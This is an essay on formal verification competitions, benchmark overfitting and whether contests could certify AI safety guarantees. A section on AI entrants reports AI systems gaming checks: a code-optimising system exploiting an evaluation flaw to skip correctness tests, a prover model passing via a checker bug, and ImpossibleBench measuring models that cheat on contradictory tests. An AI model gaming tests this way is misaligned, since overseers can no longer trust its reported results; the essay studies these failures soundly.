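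Neural network verifiers have shared the ONNX and VNN-LIB formats since 2021, which saves each team from writing its own translation of every network and makes direct comparisons possible. VNN-COMP probably deserves much of the credit, since entrants had to support the formats. BenchExec and shared file formats make it easier to find out whether a verifier has improved, but none of this proves that they made any verifier better at finding proofs.

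### The move to graphics processors

In VNN-COMP, teams choose between computers that cost the same to rent, so a team can trade one kind of hardware for another without outspending its rivals. In 2025, one option had 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, while another had 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor.

That year, four of the seven ranked tools, including α,β-CROWN (first) and NeuralSAT (second), used the machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor. PyRAT came third without a graphics processor and switched to a machine with one in 2026. nnenum's developers told Kaulen and colleagues that they had added a form of bound propagation similar to CROWN over the past few years.

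Teams seem to have learned from the winner, but they might have adopted bound propagation on graphics processors without the competition, though perhaps more slowly. Graphics processors were already standard equipment for training neural networks, and α,β-CROWN runs on PyTorch, a widely used library for that purpose. Its developers also publish their methods as research papers. At least one team used the hardware differently, since NNV used its graphics processor only for conformal prediction.

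### Does ranking make the tools alike?

Critics often object that ranked contests reward careful engineering of known methods over new ideas, so tools converge. VNN-COMP's organisers have observed this convergence. Vibecheck nearly won using mostly existing techniques, which supports the objection.

SAT solvers have converged too. In the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition, the top three solvers on satisfiable formulas were all versions of Kissat, judging by their names. Biere and colleagues compared the running times of past winners and found that solvers from the same period tend to behave alike. The most similar pair were the winners of 2021 and 2022.

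Convergence can be good, since a technique that works should spread. Biere and colleagues argue that features develop independently and "excel when merged". But convergence does harm if developers give up on methods that rarely win but solve problems other methods cannot.

March, a solver from 2011 that uses more computation to choose each step, is an example. It solved only 55 formulas in the 2023 set, the fourth-lowest count among the 35 solvers compared. Yet it was the fastest on 19 formulas, compared with 16 for the 2022 winner, and it solved one that no other solver could. March would therefore be useful to someone who can run several solvers at once, even though it would rank low by total count.

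Organisers have found partial remedies. SV-COMP excludes "meta verifiers", which mainly select and run existing verifiers, from its rankings. In 2025, VNN-COMP began publishing short papers on tools and benchmarks, which gives a team some credit for an idea even if its tool finishes last. SMT-COMP's "largest contribution" ranking deals with the problem most directly, because a solver does well in it by solving formulas that others cannot.

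### Who keeps competing?

SV-COMP has grown from 10 verifiers to 74, but this overstates the growth in participation. Beyer and Strejček's figures cover C, Java and SV-LIB.

| Edition | With a team | Of these, new | Without a team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2016 | 35 | 17 | 0 | 35 |
| 2018 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| 2025 | 35 | 6 | 27 | 62 |
| 2026 | 45 | 12 | 29 | 74 |

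The same number of verifiers had a team in 2025 as in 2016. All of the growth in the total number of verifiers between those two editions came from older tools that the organisers ran themselves. The number with a team then rose by ten in 2026.

Over its 15 editions, SV-COMP has had 134 different verifiers, of which 45 had a team in 2026. Roughly two-thirds have therefore dropped out, although some have successors under new names. Academic tools often depend on a few people, and when a doctoral student finishes, there may be nobody left to maintain the code. VNN-COMP has fewer entrants, so it is more exposed to such losses. Marabou, which placed third in 2024, was missing from the 2025 ranking.

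A tool can still be in use without a team. Infer and the C verifier CBMC are among the 29 tools without a team, and both have users outside the competition. Their developers may have had no reason to prepare an entry.

### Have users benefited?

The easiest users to identify are other tools in the contests. Many software verifiers call SMT solvers, and some also use the SAT solvers MiniSat or Glucose, so a faster solver can help a verifier even if the verifier's own method stays the same. But newer winners do not automatically replace older solvers, since some verifiers still use MiniSat, whose best-known version dates from 2008.

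Solvers that compete in SMT-COMP are also used at large scale in industry. Amazon Web Services checks its customers' access policies with SMT solvers, including cvc5 and its predecessor, and reported in 2022 that it ran about a billion such queries a day. This shows that the solvers are useful, but not that the competition made them so. SMT-COMP also doesn't measure the work Amazon's engineers had to do to translate the policies into formulas and hide the logic from customers.

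A software verifier can be useful in industry and still do poorly in the contest. Amazon's engineers have used CBMC to verify the C library that supplies some of SV-COMP's tasks. In SV-COMP 2026, an unsupported version of CBMC scored 11,066 points overall, about a third of the winner's total, and −1,690 on software systems. Engineers who verify their own code can choose suitable limits, write assumptions about the inputs and investigate false alarms. In SV-COMP, a verifier gets 15 minutes and no help, so the results may be a poor guide to how a tool performs when experts use it.

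Companies also take part in the contests. The representative for JBMC, the winning Java verifier, is from the software company Diffblue, and the one for PROTON, the winner in termination, is from Tata Consultancy Services. Dartagnan's representative works for Huawei, which sponsored the prizes, and Intel supplied tasks. These companies evidently think the research is worth supporting, but outsiders can't tell from this how often they use the tools or which faults the tools have prevented.

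The case for neural network verifiers is weaker. Collins Aerospace described its aircraft-maintenance networks to Kaulen and colleagues as a realistic use case for future avionics. It hoped to bring verification researchers closer to an industry that needs approval from certification authorities. This could plausibly lead to practical use, but a benchmark is not evidence that anyone has used these tools to certify an aircraft.

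## Do high scores carry over to problems outside the benchmark?

A medal reflects how a tool did on one set of tasks, and in SV-COMP the tool's developers could study all of those tasks beforehand. Someone with a new program wants to know how often the tool will reach a verdict and how often that verdict will be wrong. If the tool supplies a proof and a trustworthy checker accepts it, the user hardly needs the score to judge whether the verdict is right, because the check is as reliable on a new problem as on an old one. Otherwise the user has to extrapolate from the competition results.

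Gerhold and Hartmanns (2023), in *Reproduction Report for SV-COMP 2023*, reran part of the competition on the organisers' computers, using the archived tools and scripts. They obtained the same ranking, with minor differences in scores that they attributed to small variations in running time. This is good evidence that the organisers measure accurately, but it doesn't show whether high scores carry over to other problems. The rerun used the same tasks, so a tool that suited them unusually well would have scored well again.

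### Fitting a tool to known tasks

In SV-COMP's 2026 training phase, the organisers ran about seven times as many verification runs as a complete evaluation needs. Each round lets a team fix bugs, which also helps users, and adjust settings, which may not help them. Suppose a verifier tries a quick method first and switches to a slower one after a fixed time. The team can try twenty switching times and keep the one that solves the most tasks. Part of the gain will come from tasks that happened to fall within the limit, and a different switching time may work better on other programs.

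SMT-COMP draws its formulas at random from a library after teams submit their solvers. This prevents teams from tuning a solver to the sample, but they can still tune it to the library, and a solver that fits the whole library will fit any sample from it.

VNN-COMP's rules only partly prevent teams from tuning their tools to the benchmarks. In 2025, teams had to choose their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. For many benchmarks, a script draws the final inputs, such as the test images, at random. But the networks stay the same, and teams may use different settings for each benchmark. NNV's developers told Kaulen and colleagues that they tailor their approach to each benchmark, and PyRAT also has different modes for different benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team published a separate competition version of its tool and asks people to use the main version for anything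 except reproducing the competition results.

Someone who wants to verify a new network doesn't start with settings tuned for it, so the scores probably overstate what these tools achieve without an expert. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning, and it came second in 2025. This suggests that a tool can score well without settings for each benchmark, although NeuralSAT's defaults may reflect earlier editions of the competition.

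A solver could also recognise a formula and return a stored answer. SMT-COMP scrambles its formulas to prevent this. To stop solvers from carrying information from one formula to the next, it keeps anything they write during a run in temporary memory, deletes it afterwards, and forbids contact with other machines.

However, the scrambler changes a formula only slightly, so a solver could still recognise it by its size and overall structure. There is also no sharp line between recognising a formula and having a good heuristic. A rule such as "if the formula has arrays and more than 10,000 variables, use the second method" may reflect a real insight about arrays or may pick out a single family in the library, and the rule looks the same either way.

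Organisers could keep all the tasks secret until the tools are final. VerifyThis effectively does this by setting new problems every year. In SV-COMP, secrecy would make wrong expected verdicts harder to catch, because the training phase lets dozens of verifiers expose them. A secret set can also be used only once, and somebody outside the competing teams would have to prepare it.

### Who deserves credit for a combination of tools?

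Selecting among existing verifiers is an especially easy way to fit a public collection. SV-COMP's results list the best verifier in each category, and a short program could use that list to decide which one to run. Using the winners of the six main C categories in 2026, it would work like this:

| Kind of task | Verifier to run | Score in the category | Contribution to overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
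| Reaching a forbidden function | CPAchecker | 12,866 | 5,430 |
| Memory safety | Symbiotic | 4,738 | 6,935 |
| Concurrency | Deagle | 4,630 | 8,992 |
| Overflows | UParalizer | 11,049 | 8,157 |
| Termination | PROTON | 3,368 | 9,522 |
| Software systems | Mopsa | 2,746 | 3,792 |

The total is about 42,800 points, 36% more than UAutomizer's winning score. The program would contain no verification method of its own. It would have to work out the category from the file, but most categories are easy to tell apart.

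SV-COMP calls such tools meta verifiers. Under the definition its community approved in 2023, a meta verifier combines at least two existing components, and each of its results "can be computed by some of its components alone". The organisers run meta verifiers and publish their scores but exclude them from the rankings. In 2026 the exclusion did not change the overall medals. Nacpa, the best meta verifier in the overall C category, scored 21,627 points, which would have put it seventh among the tools with a team.

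The exclusion settles who gets the credit but does much less to prevent overfitting. A single verifier may contain many methods and choose between them in the same way, and developers can fit this internal selector to the public tasks just as closely as an external one. Beyer and Strejček list more than a dozen techniques for CPAchecker and cite a paper about its "strategy selection". VeriAbsL, which had the highest score on tasks about whether a program can reach a forbidden function, uses "strategy prediction", judging by the title of its competition paper.

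SMT-COMP has a finer classification. A *portfolio* runs several solvers on the same formula, which the rules generally allow only in the parallel track. A *wrapper* hands subtasks, such as simplifying the formula, to other solvers. A *derived solver* extends another group's solver, and its name must begin with that solver's name. Since 2026, its developers must also submit their source code so that the original team can use the improvements.

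In 2026, Winterer and colleagues also introduced a rule that a derived solver can win a division only if its PAR-2 score is at least 10% lower than its base solver's. PAR-2 adds up running times and counts each unsolved formula as twice the time limit, or 40 minutes in the main track.

Suppose a division has 1,000 formulas and the base solver solves 900 of them in an average of one minute. Its total is

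900 × 1 + 100 × 40 = 4,900 minutes

A derived solver has to save 490 minutes. Each additional formula it solves in one minute saves 39 minutes, so it must solve 13 more formulas if nothing else changes. If the base solver had solved only 500 formulas, the derived one would have to solve 53 more. The threshold is higher when the base solver leaves more formulas unsolved.

This threshold prevents someone from winning with a trivial change to another team's solver. But the 13 formulas may all come from one family, and the rules count a solver as derived even if only its strategy selection was changed. The threshold also doesn't apply to teams that adjust their own solvers. An experiment is needed to measure how a tool does on problems from outside the benchmark, and none of these rules provides one.

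### What happened on new programs?

Few published experiments test verifiers on problems outside the benchmark. One used ARG-V, the tool that turns GitHub projects into Java tasks. On a small sample of 68 newly generated programs, all four leading Java verifiers had lower accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases a tool finds) than on the existing benchmark collection.

*Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (Westhofen, Berger and Katoen, 2020) reports a more detailed test of 11 verifiers from SV-COMP 2019 on two research prototypes from Ford. One prototype decides when to open and close a car's driveline, and the other controls the clutch. Together they have about 3,900 lines of C and 179 formal requirements, nearly all of the form "this condition always holds". The verifiers ran with their competition settings, but with two hours of processor time per requirement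 instead of SV-COMP's 15 minutes.

| Tool | Share of requirements settled |
|---|---|
| BTC EmbeddedValidator, a commercial tool | 80% |
| CBMC with a small extension | 63% |
| CBMC | about 20% |
| UTaipan | about 20% |
| ESBMC | 10% |
| CPAchecker, UAutomizer and four others | at most 5% each |
| 2LS and SMACK | 0% |

CPAchecker and UAutomizer, which took the top two places in SV-COMP 2026, were thus among the weakest tools here, though in versions from 2019.

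Many verifiers ran out of time or memory, but others failed because of ordinary bugs. UAutomizer stopped with an error on 40 of the second program's 74 requirements, in 38 cases because it didn't recognise a named constant. ESBMC failed on 97% of the requirements for the first program, apparently because it passed faulty input to its SMT solver. CPAchecker could not run at all until its developers fixed a bug in how it read type names, which they did quickly. SV-COMP's training phase would probably have exposed such bugs if its collection had contained similar code. A high score therefore partly reflects how thoroughly a team has debugged its verifier on the kinds of code in the collection.

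The small extension to CBMC shows how much a tool's results depend on how well it suits the program. CBMC normally checks a limited number of passes through a loop, which is good for finding violations but rarely yields a proof for a controller that runs forever. Westhofen and colleagues added k-induction, which proves that a property holds for the first k passes and that whenever it has held for k passes in a row, it also holds for the next one. Their extension works only for programs with a single unbounded main loop, which is how these controllers are built. The extended CBMC settled about three times as many requirements as the original.

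A tool specialised for other problems can also do poorly on the benchmark. The commercial tool has trouble with memory allocation and many standard libraries, so Westhofen and colleagues considered it unsuitable for a direct comparison on SV-COMP's tasks. It might well have ranked near the bottom.

The study provides less evidence about wrong answers, because nobody had recorded the correct ones. On the second program, the tools contradicted each other on 18 of the 74 requirements. In 16 of these cases, UTaipan reported a violation that no other tool confirmed. If the other tools were right, over 40% of UTaipan's definite answers in the study were wrong. But the researchers did not examine the code by hand, and validators confirmed only one witness in the entire experiment.

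The evidence is also limited because it covers two programs of one type and the tools are seven years old. Confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing the code, so it was new to the verifiers' developers, as a good test requires, but nobody else can repeat the experiment. The researchers also designed their extension with these programs in mind, so its 63% may not carry over to other programs either.

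Dominik Winterer, who chairs SMT-COMP, states in its rules that he runs large-scale campaigns to find wrong answers from SMT solvers. In 2020 he and two colleagues took existing formulas and replaced individual operators with others of the same type, such as "less than" with "at most". When two solvers disagreed about the result, at least one had a bug. The three found hundreds of confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two of the most widely used solvers, many of which produced wrong answers. Solvers with few errors in the contest can still make mistakes on formulas only slightly different from existing ones.

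Biere and colleagues' comparison of SAT solvers is more encouraging. Progress carried over to formulas newer than nearly all the solvers, although those formulas came from the same competition.

In SV-COMP 2026, UAutomizer earned 52% of the available points across all C tasks, but only 10% in the category for software systems. Mopsa won that category with 38%. UAutomizer's lower score there may reflect overfitting, or real software may simply be harder to verify. Either way, a user with a device driver to verify would learn more from that category's results than from the overall ranking.

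### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose a verifier gives a wrong answer with probability p on each task, independently of the others. The chance that it makes no errors on n tasks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The probability that a tool with error rate p makes no errors on n tasks drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a tool has made no errors on n tasks, we can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. For SV-COMP's 36,402 C tasks, the limit would be 0.008%, or one error in about 12,000 tasks. To show with the same confidence that a tool errs less than once in a million tasks, the organisers would need three million tasks without an error.

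SV-COMP violates all three of the calculation's assumptions, because its tasks are not independent, they are not drawn at random from the problems the user cares about, and the developers have already seen them.

Many tasks are variants of the same program, so a verifier that gets one right will often get the others right. The 36,402 tasks belong to 46 base categories. In the extreme case where a verifier is either right or wrong about an entire category, there are only 46 independent observations, and the limit becomes 3/46, or 6.5%. The correct limit is between 0.008% and 6.5%, but we can't determine where from the results alone.

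The training phase creates another problem, because a team can keep fixing its tool until the errors disappear. After that, only new tasks can measure the error rate.

People also tend to notice the tools with clean records. If 20 verifiers each have a true error rate of exactly 3/n, each has a 5% chance of completing n independent tasks without an error, so the chance that at least one of them does is 64%. A user who picks that verifier will be too optimistic about its reliability.

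A verifier's "holds" verdicts may be less reliable on new programs even if it performs just as well on correct programs and on faulty ones, because more of the new programs may be faulty. Suppose it wrongly clears 1% of faulty programs and proves half of the correct ones. If two-thirds of 1,000 programs are correct, as in SV-COMP, it would give about three wrong proofs and 333 right ones, so 1% of its "holds" verdicts would be wrong. If the 1,000 programs are unfinished and 900 are faulty, it would give nine wrong proofs and 50 right ones, so 15% would be wrong. To judge how reliable the verdicts are, a user would therefore need to know roughly how many of the new programs are faulty, which is often what they are running the verifier to find out.

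### When the entrant is an AI system

Language models can fit a benchmark without anyone intending it. SV-COMP's programs and expected verdicts are public, as are many solutions to VerifyThis problems, so they may be in a model's training data. Renaming the variables is unlikely to help much, since a model may still recognise the algorithm.

*Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (2025) dealt with this by including unpublished programs. It tested Marmaragan, a tool that uses a language model, in this case GPT-4o from 2024, to write the annotations a program needs for a proof in SPARK. Of the 71 programs, 36 came from a project that could not have been in the model's training data, and Marmaragan solved 16 of these (44%). Its two best runs each solved 24 of all 71 (34%), so there is no sign that it depended on familiar programs. When the researchers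 repeated those two runs, the totals rose to 25 and 26, so a difference of one or two programs between two models would mean very little.

New problems can also differ in kind from those in the benchmark. *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models have nearly saturated some benchmarks of isolated functions, and that these benchmarks leave out the dependencies between the parts of a real program. Its own benchmark, RVBench, takes tasks from four open-source Verus projects, including a security module for virtual machines and a distributed data store. These tasks are closer to how engineers use verification, but the projects are public, so models may have seen these proofs too.

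AI systems have also passed checks without meeting the requirements being checked. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system for writing graphics-processor code had made some programs 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users found that some of the results were wrong. The company acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check, and it tightened the evaluation.

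Proof checkers can also accept invalid proofs. In 2025, Lean users found that some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, had passed only because of a bug in the checking software. If developers train a model by rewarding every proof the checker accepts, they also reinforce the proofs it accepts by mistake, so the model can learn to exploit a bug without anyone planning to cheat.

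New tools for Lean, such as SafeVerify and Comparator, address this by comparing the submitted theorem with the organisers' own copy, rejecting assumptions that the organisers have not approved, and running the proof through Lean's core checker again. They check the statement and the proof, but not whether the specification is strong enough.

ImpossibleBench, a programming benchmark from late 2025, measures the problem directly by altering the tests for ordinary tasks so that they contradict the written description. A model can pass these tests only by violating the description, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Hiding the tests from the models cut the pass rate to nearly zero, but it also made the models worse at the ordinary tasks. The design resembles that of SoundnessBench, in which every "holds" verdict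 is wrong.

The formal methods contests have had less need to guard their scoring against exploitation. Most entrants are researchers who publish under their own names, and if a team were caught exploiting the scoring scripts, the damage to its reputation would far outweigh the value of a medal. An AI system has no reputation to protect, and it can try thousands of variations in the time a team needs for one. If an AI system searched for whatever earns points at VNN-COMP, it could easily end up claiming proofs it doesn't have on tasks where no rival can find a counterexample.

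## Which of these practices would work for AI safety guarantees?

The organizers of a contest for AI safety guarantees need to agree on what "guarantee" means before they design a scoring scheme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a definition with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows, with evidence that others can audit, that the system meets the specification in that model.

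ARCH-COMP's cruise-control task has all three parts: equations of motion for two cars, a minimum gap between them, and a tool that tries to prove that the controller keeps the gap. Most VNN-COMP tasks have no world model, because the property to be proved concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Such a proof can show that a network will advise a left turn, but not that the turn avoids the collision.

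Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale, which for verifiers runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not covered. Standardised tests and automated attacks on a system fall below that level, as would a VNN-COMP tool that only samples inputs.

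Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee, and the paper includes a simple way to calculate by how much. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A property proved for n steps then holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The cruise controller makes 50 decisions in five seconds, so if ε is 0.1%, the proof supports about 95% confidence. An hour of driving takes 36,000 decisions. For the proof to support 99.9% confidence over that hour, the model could be wrong at most about once in 36 million steps.

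### How ARIA's plans changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is backing research of this kind with £59 million, according to the web page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme. The programme started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. It originally aimed to show AI systems doing useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that requires such guarantees.

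Nine teams worked on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of their projects. One uses PRISM, a tool that analyses probabilistic models, to check AI systems that manage business processes. The other, SAGEflex, concerns AI agents that coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Its team planned to produce safety specifications, a series of test problems and software for benchmarking solutions, which is much of what a contest on this subject would need.

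In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the strand that would have developed specialised AI models to use the programme's tools. ARIA (2025) said it would probably have selected none of the applicants, because it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without its help. Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for that strand into tools for modelling and proof, and concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and will finish at the end of 2027.

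ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. It dropped a planned second call for applications that involve physical systems, although the existing projects will run to completion. Another round of applications closed on 31 October 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

ARIA's programme has shifted from guarantees about AI systems acting in the physical world towards guarantees about software, where exact specifications and trustworthy checks are much easier to obtain. ARIA says it still believes in the original vision and attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the method.

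### Four conditions

The existing contests work because their tasks roughly meet four conditions: the property is exact, all entrants can read the same format, somebody can check the answers without trusting the tool, and several independent teams take part. AI safety claims vary greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| Claim | Exact property? | Shared format? | Trustworthy check? | Independent entrants? |
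|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small network is robust | Yes | Yes | Only for violations | Yes, with similar methods |
| A controller is safe within a stated model | Yes | Partly | Partly | Few |
| AI-written code is correct | Once somebody has specified it | One for each proof language | Yes, for the proof | Many |
| A general chatbot is harmless in open use | No | No | No | Many developers, but no common task |

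VNN-COMP already runs a contest for the first kind of claim. Its main gap is the lack of certificates for "holds" verdicts. Without them, only a rival's counterexample can expose a wrong verdict, so it matters more that the entrants are independent. The leading tools are less independent than the number of teams suggests. Kaulen and colleagues report that the top two tools in 2025, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both listed Gurobi as required software. A fault in Gurobi could produce the same wrong verdict in both. If VNN-COMP required proofs and had a trustworthy checker, as the SAT Competition does, it would not matter how similar the tools were.

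ARCH-COMP supplies exact properties for controllers, but they are exact only relative to its equations. In one task, a network drives a simplified car, and the proof has to cover every value between −0.0001 and 0.0001 of an error term in the equation for the car's acceleration. This is a sensible way to represent unpredictable disturbances, but the proof would not cover a real car that met a stronger one.

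The four tools in this category did not all solve the same version of each problem. According to Sasaki and colleagues, two of them, CROWN-Reach and immrax, use CROWN to bound the controller's output. An error in that method could therefore affect both.

Certificates would help here too. Ammann wants AI systems to search for functions that prove a controller safe, such as the Lyapunov functions in VNN-COMP's drone benchmark. Finding such a function may be very hard, but checking one takes much less computation, so a small trusted program could do it. A contest could then accept entries from anyone, including AI systems whose workings nobody understands.

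No certificate can show that the equations describe the real car. Organisers could have a jury examine the world model, much as VerifyThis judges examine specifications, or test the model's predictions against recordings of real drives. They should report the result separately from the proof, so that readers can tell whether the model or the proof needs fixing.

### AI-written code comes closest

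Code meets the conditions best, if someone has written a good specification. The organisers can publish the specification, have each entrant submit a program with a proof, and run a small proof checker. An invalid proof earns nothing, so the contest needs no penalty to discourage guessing. The organisers would still need the protections against altered theorems and unapproved assumptions that AI entrants have made necessary.

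Language models that write proofs could make formal verification practical for far more software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, puts the effort of verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. The call also cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which language models had to write both the code and the proof. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Models have improved since, but the gap between languages is a reason to rank entrants separately for each one, unless the organisers can translate the same specifications into all of them.

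In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a larger example, a set of proofs about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. AI agents in its AlphaProof Code system wrote the proofs in Lean. About 1.2 million lines dealt with the mathematics of the encryption, and another 5.3 million connected the compiled program to a formal description of the processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Because the proof is about the compiled program, it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

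The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that the four-week project covered only parts of the protocol, so Tom's Hardware goes too far in calling the proof complete and concluding that Signal is safe. People had also written the code being verified, so the project shows what AI can do with proofs but not whether AI-written programs are correct. Even this project needed a world model, because the agents had to define what each processor instruction does and how Linux runs a program. If one of those definitions is wrong, a valid proof may not apply to a real phone.

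The researchers also tested whether their system could tell good code from bad by putting two real bugs, which Signal had already fixed, back into a copy of the code. The system proved both faulty versions unsafe, according to a Punjabi-language report by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). A proof that code is unsafe is more informative than a failure to prove it safe, which might only mean that the system ran out of time. A contest could run the same test on a larger scale by mixing correct programs with versions that contain planted bugs and requiring a proof that each program is safe or unsafe.

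The specification still needs checking. Human experts reviewed every specification in the Signal project. The agents also flagged 1% of the codebase for people to check, which would be about 65,000 lines if the figure refers to the Lean code.

### Could a contest score a chatbot's harmlessness?

Dalrymple and colleagues use the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice to show how hard specifications can be to write. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable method for reading a model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

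Contest organisers could replace the real requirement with one that is easier to check. For example, they could list dangerous chemicals and forbid replies that name them. This rule is exact and a program could check it, but a developer could satisfy it by training the model to describe the chemicals without naming them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A contest makes the problem worse because entrants win by optimising for the measure.

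Running a chatbot on one prompt may also fail to confirm a violation, because the reply alone may not settle whether it was harmful. A true statement, for example, can mislead people when somebody quotes it out of context. The existing contests don't have this problem. At VNN-COMP, the organisers can confirm a violation by running the network on one input. If each developer in a chatbot contest chose its own definition of harm, the results would mostly reflect differences between those definitions.

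Contests in which people try to make chatbots misbehave are still useful because they find failures that developers can fix. But a chatbot that passes may misbehave when the next user enters a prompt that no contestant tried.

Organisers can get further by setting tasks about the software around the model. Suppose an AI agent is allowed to change files in only one folder. A small program between the agent and the computer can block every other change, whatever the model outputs. The property is exact, and the proof concerns ordinary code, so all four conditions can hold. Such a guarantee would limit what the agent can do by itself, but it would not make the agent's advice any less harmful. One aim of ARIA's new cybersecurity projects is to contain AI agents.

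### How large would the penalty have to be?

VNN-COMP's penalty for a wrong answer is 15 times the reward for a correct one, so entrants gain on average by answering whenever they are more than 93.75% confident. That threshold is far too low for a safety guarantee. Raising it to 99.9% would take a penalty of 999 times the reward, so if a correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one would lose 9,990. Even then, an entrant could finish with a positive score while giving almost one wrong guarantee in a thousand.

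This assumes that the organisers find every error. If they found only one wrong proof in ten, they would need a penalty of 9,999 times the reward to have the same effect.

Such penalties also require nearly perfect expected verdicts. If one of 500 expected verdicts were wrong, a verifier that answered every task correctly would earn 499 points and lose 999. It would finish with −500, behind an entrant that always answered "unknown".

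Disqualification for any error looks simpler, but its effect depends on how much an entrant has to lose. Suppose an entrant already has V correct answers, worth one point each, and is considering another answer that is right with probability p. If it answers, it ends up with V + 1 points with probability p and otherwise with nothing. Answering therefore raises its expected score if

p > V/(V + 1)

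An entrant with 999 points needs 99.9% confidence before answering, one with nine points needs only 90%, and one with no points loses nothing by guessing. Organisers could discourage weak entrants from guessing by excluding any team that makes an error from the next edition.

None of this is necessary where a verified checker can reject every bad proof. High penalties make more sense where no such checker exists, and errors are often hardest to find in those cases.

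### Can a probability stand beside a proof?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept several kinds of guarantee. A verifier may prove that a system always meets its specification, prove an upper limit on the probability of failure, or estimate that limit with a method that becomes more accurate the longer it runs. A contest could include all of these but would have to check each kind differently.

A proof can be about a probability. Suppose a car has two sensors, each with a 1% chance of missing an obstacle, and their failures are independent. The chance that both miss it is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, and another program can check that calculation. If fog affects both sensors at once, the independence assumption is wrong and so is the result, but the fault is in the world model. A results table could list this verified bound alongside an ordinary proof, with "0.01%" for one and "0" for the other.

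By contrast, a single failure does not refute an estimate from samples. If a tool reports a failure rate of at most 0.1%, the organisers might run the system on 10,000 new random inputs and expect up to about ten failures. If they saw 20 or more, they could reject the tool's figure with some confidence, since a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail that often in only about 0.3% of such tests. Testing a limit of one in a million the same way would take about ten million runs.

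All tools would also have to draw inputs from the same distribution. Otherwise one tool could report a lower failure rate than another just because its inputs were easier. The organisers should publish the distribution with each task and rank sampled estimates separately. For each answer, they should record the kind of guarantee, the limit and the assumptions.

### Can proofs reach real-world harm?

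Critics of guaranteed safe AI accept that proofs about software can be sound, but doubt that anyone can extend them to the dangers people worry about most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has fully described in symbols the physical world where harm happens.

Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so verifying software cannot address the other 80%. ARIA similarly estimates that attacks on the code itself account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, a figure that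 excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers.

Dickson thinks the models needed for biological threats are far out of reach. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so a whole brain at that resolution would need about a billion terabytes.

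In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that some proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves. He also expects developers who use only verified tools to lose out to those who build generally capable AI.

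Defenders reply that the critics have chosen needlessly ambitious claims. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The machine would need to recognise sequences on a list, not simulate a human body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but it does not help with a new one missing from the list, the case that most concerns Dickson.

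Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model need not predict everything. It can allow for a range of behaviour, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe throughout that range. For the cruise controller, the model could let the driver in front brake at any moment and as hard as the brakes allow, so nobody would have to predict the driver. But the controller may then have to keep a very large gap. For a system that talks to millions of people, requiring safety across everything they might do could rule out every useful action.

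They also reply that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But a guarantee has to rule out every harmful plan that would work, while the system needs to find only one, and it might do so by trial and error without any model good enough for a proof.

Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. This is an advantage because other people can then challenge the assumptions. But the assumptions may still not be accurate enough, and a proof built on them may not be worth producing.

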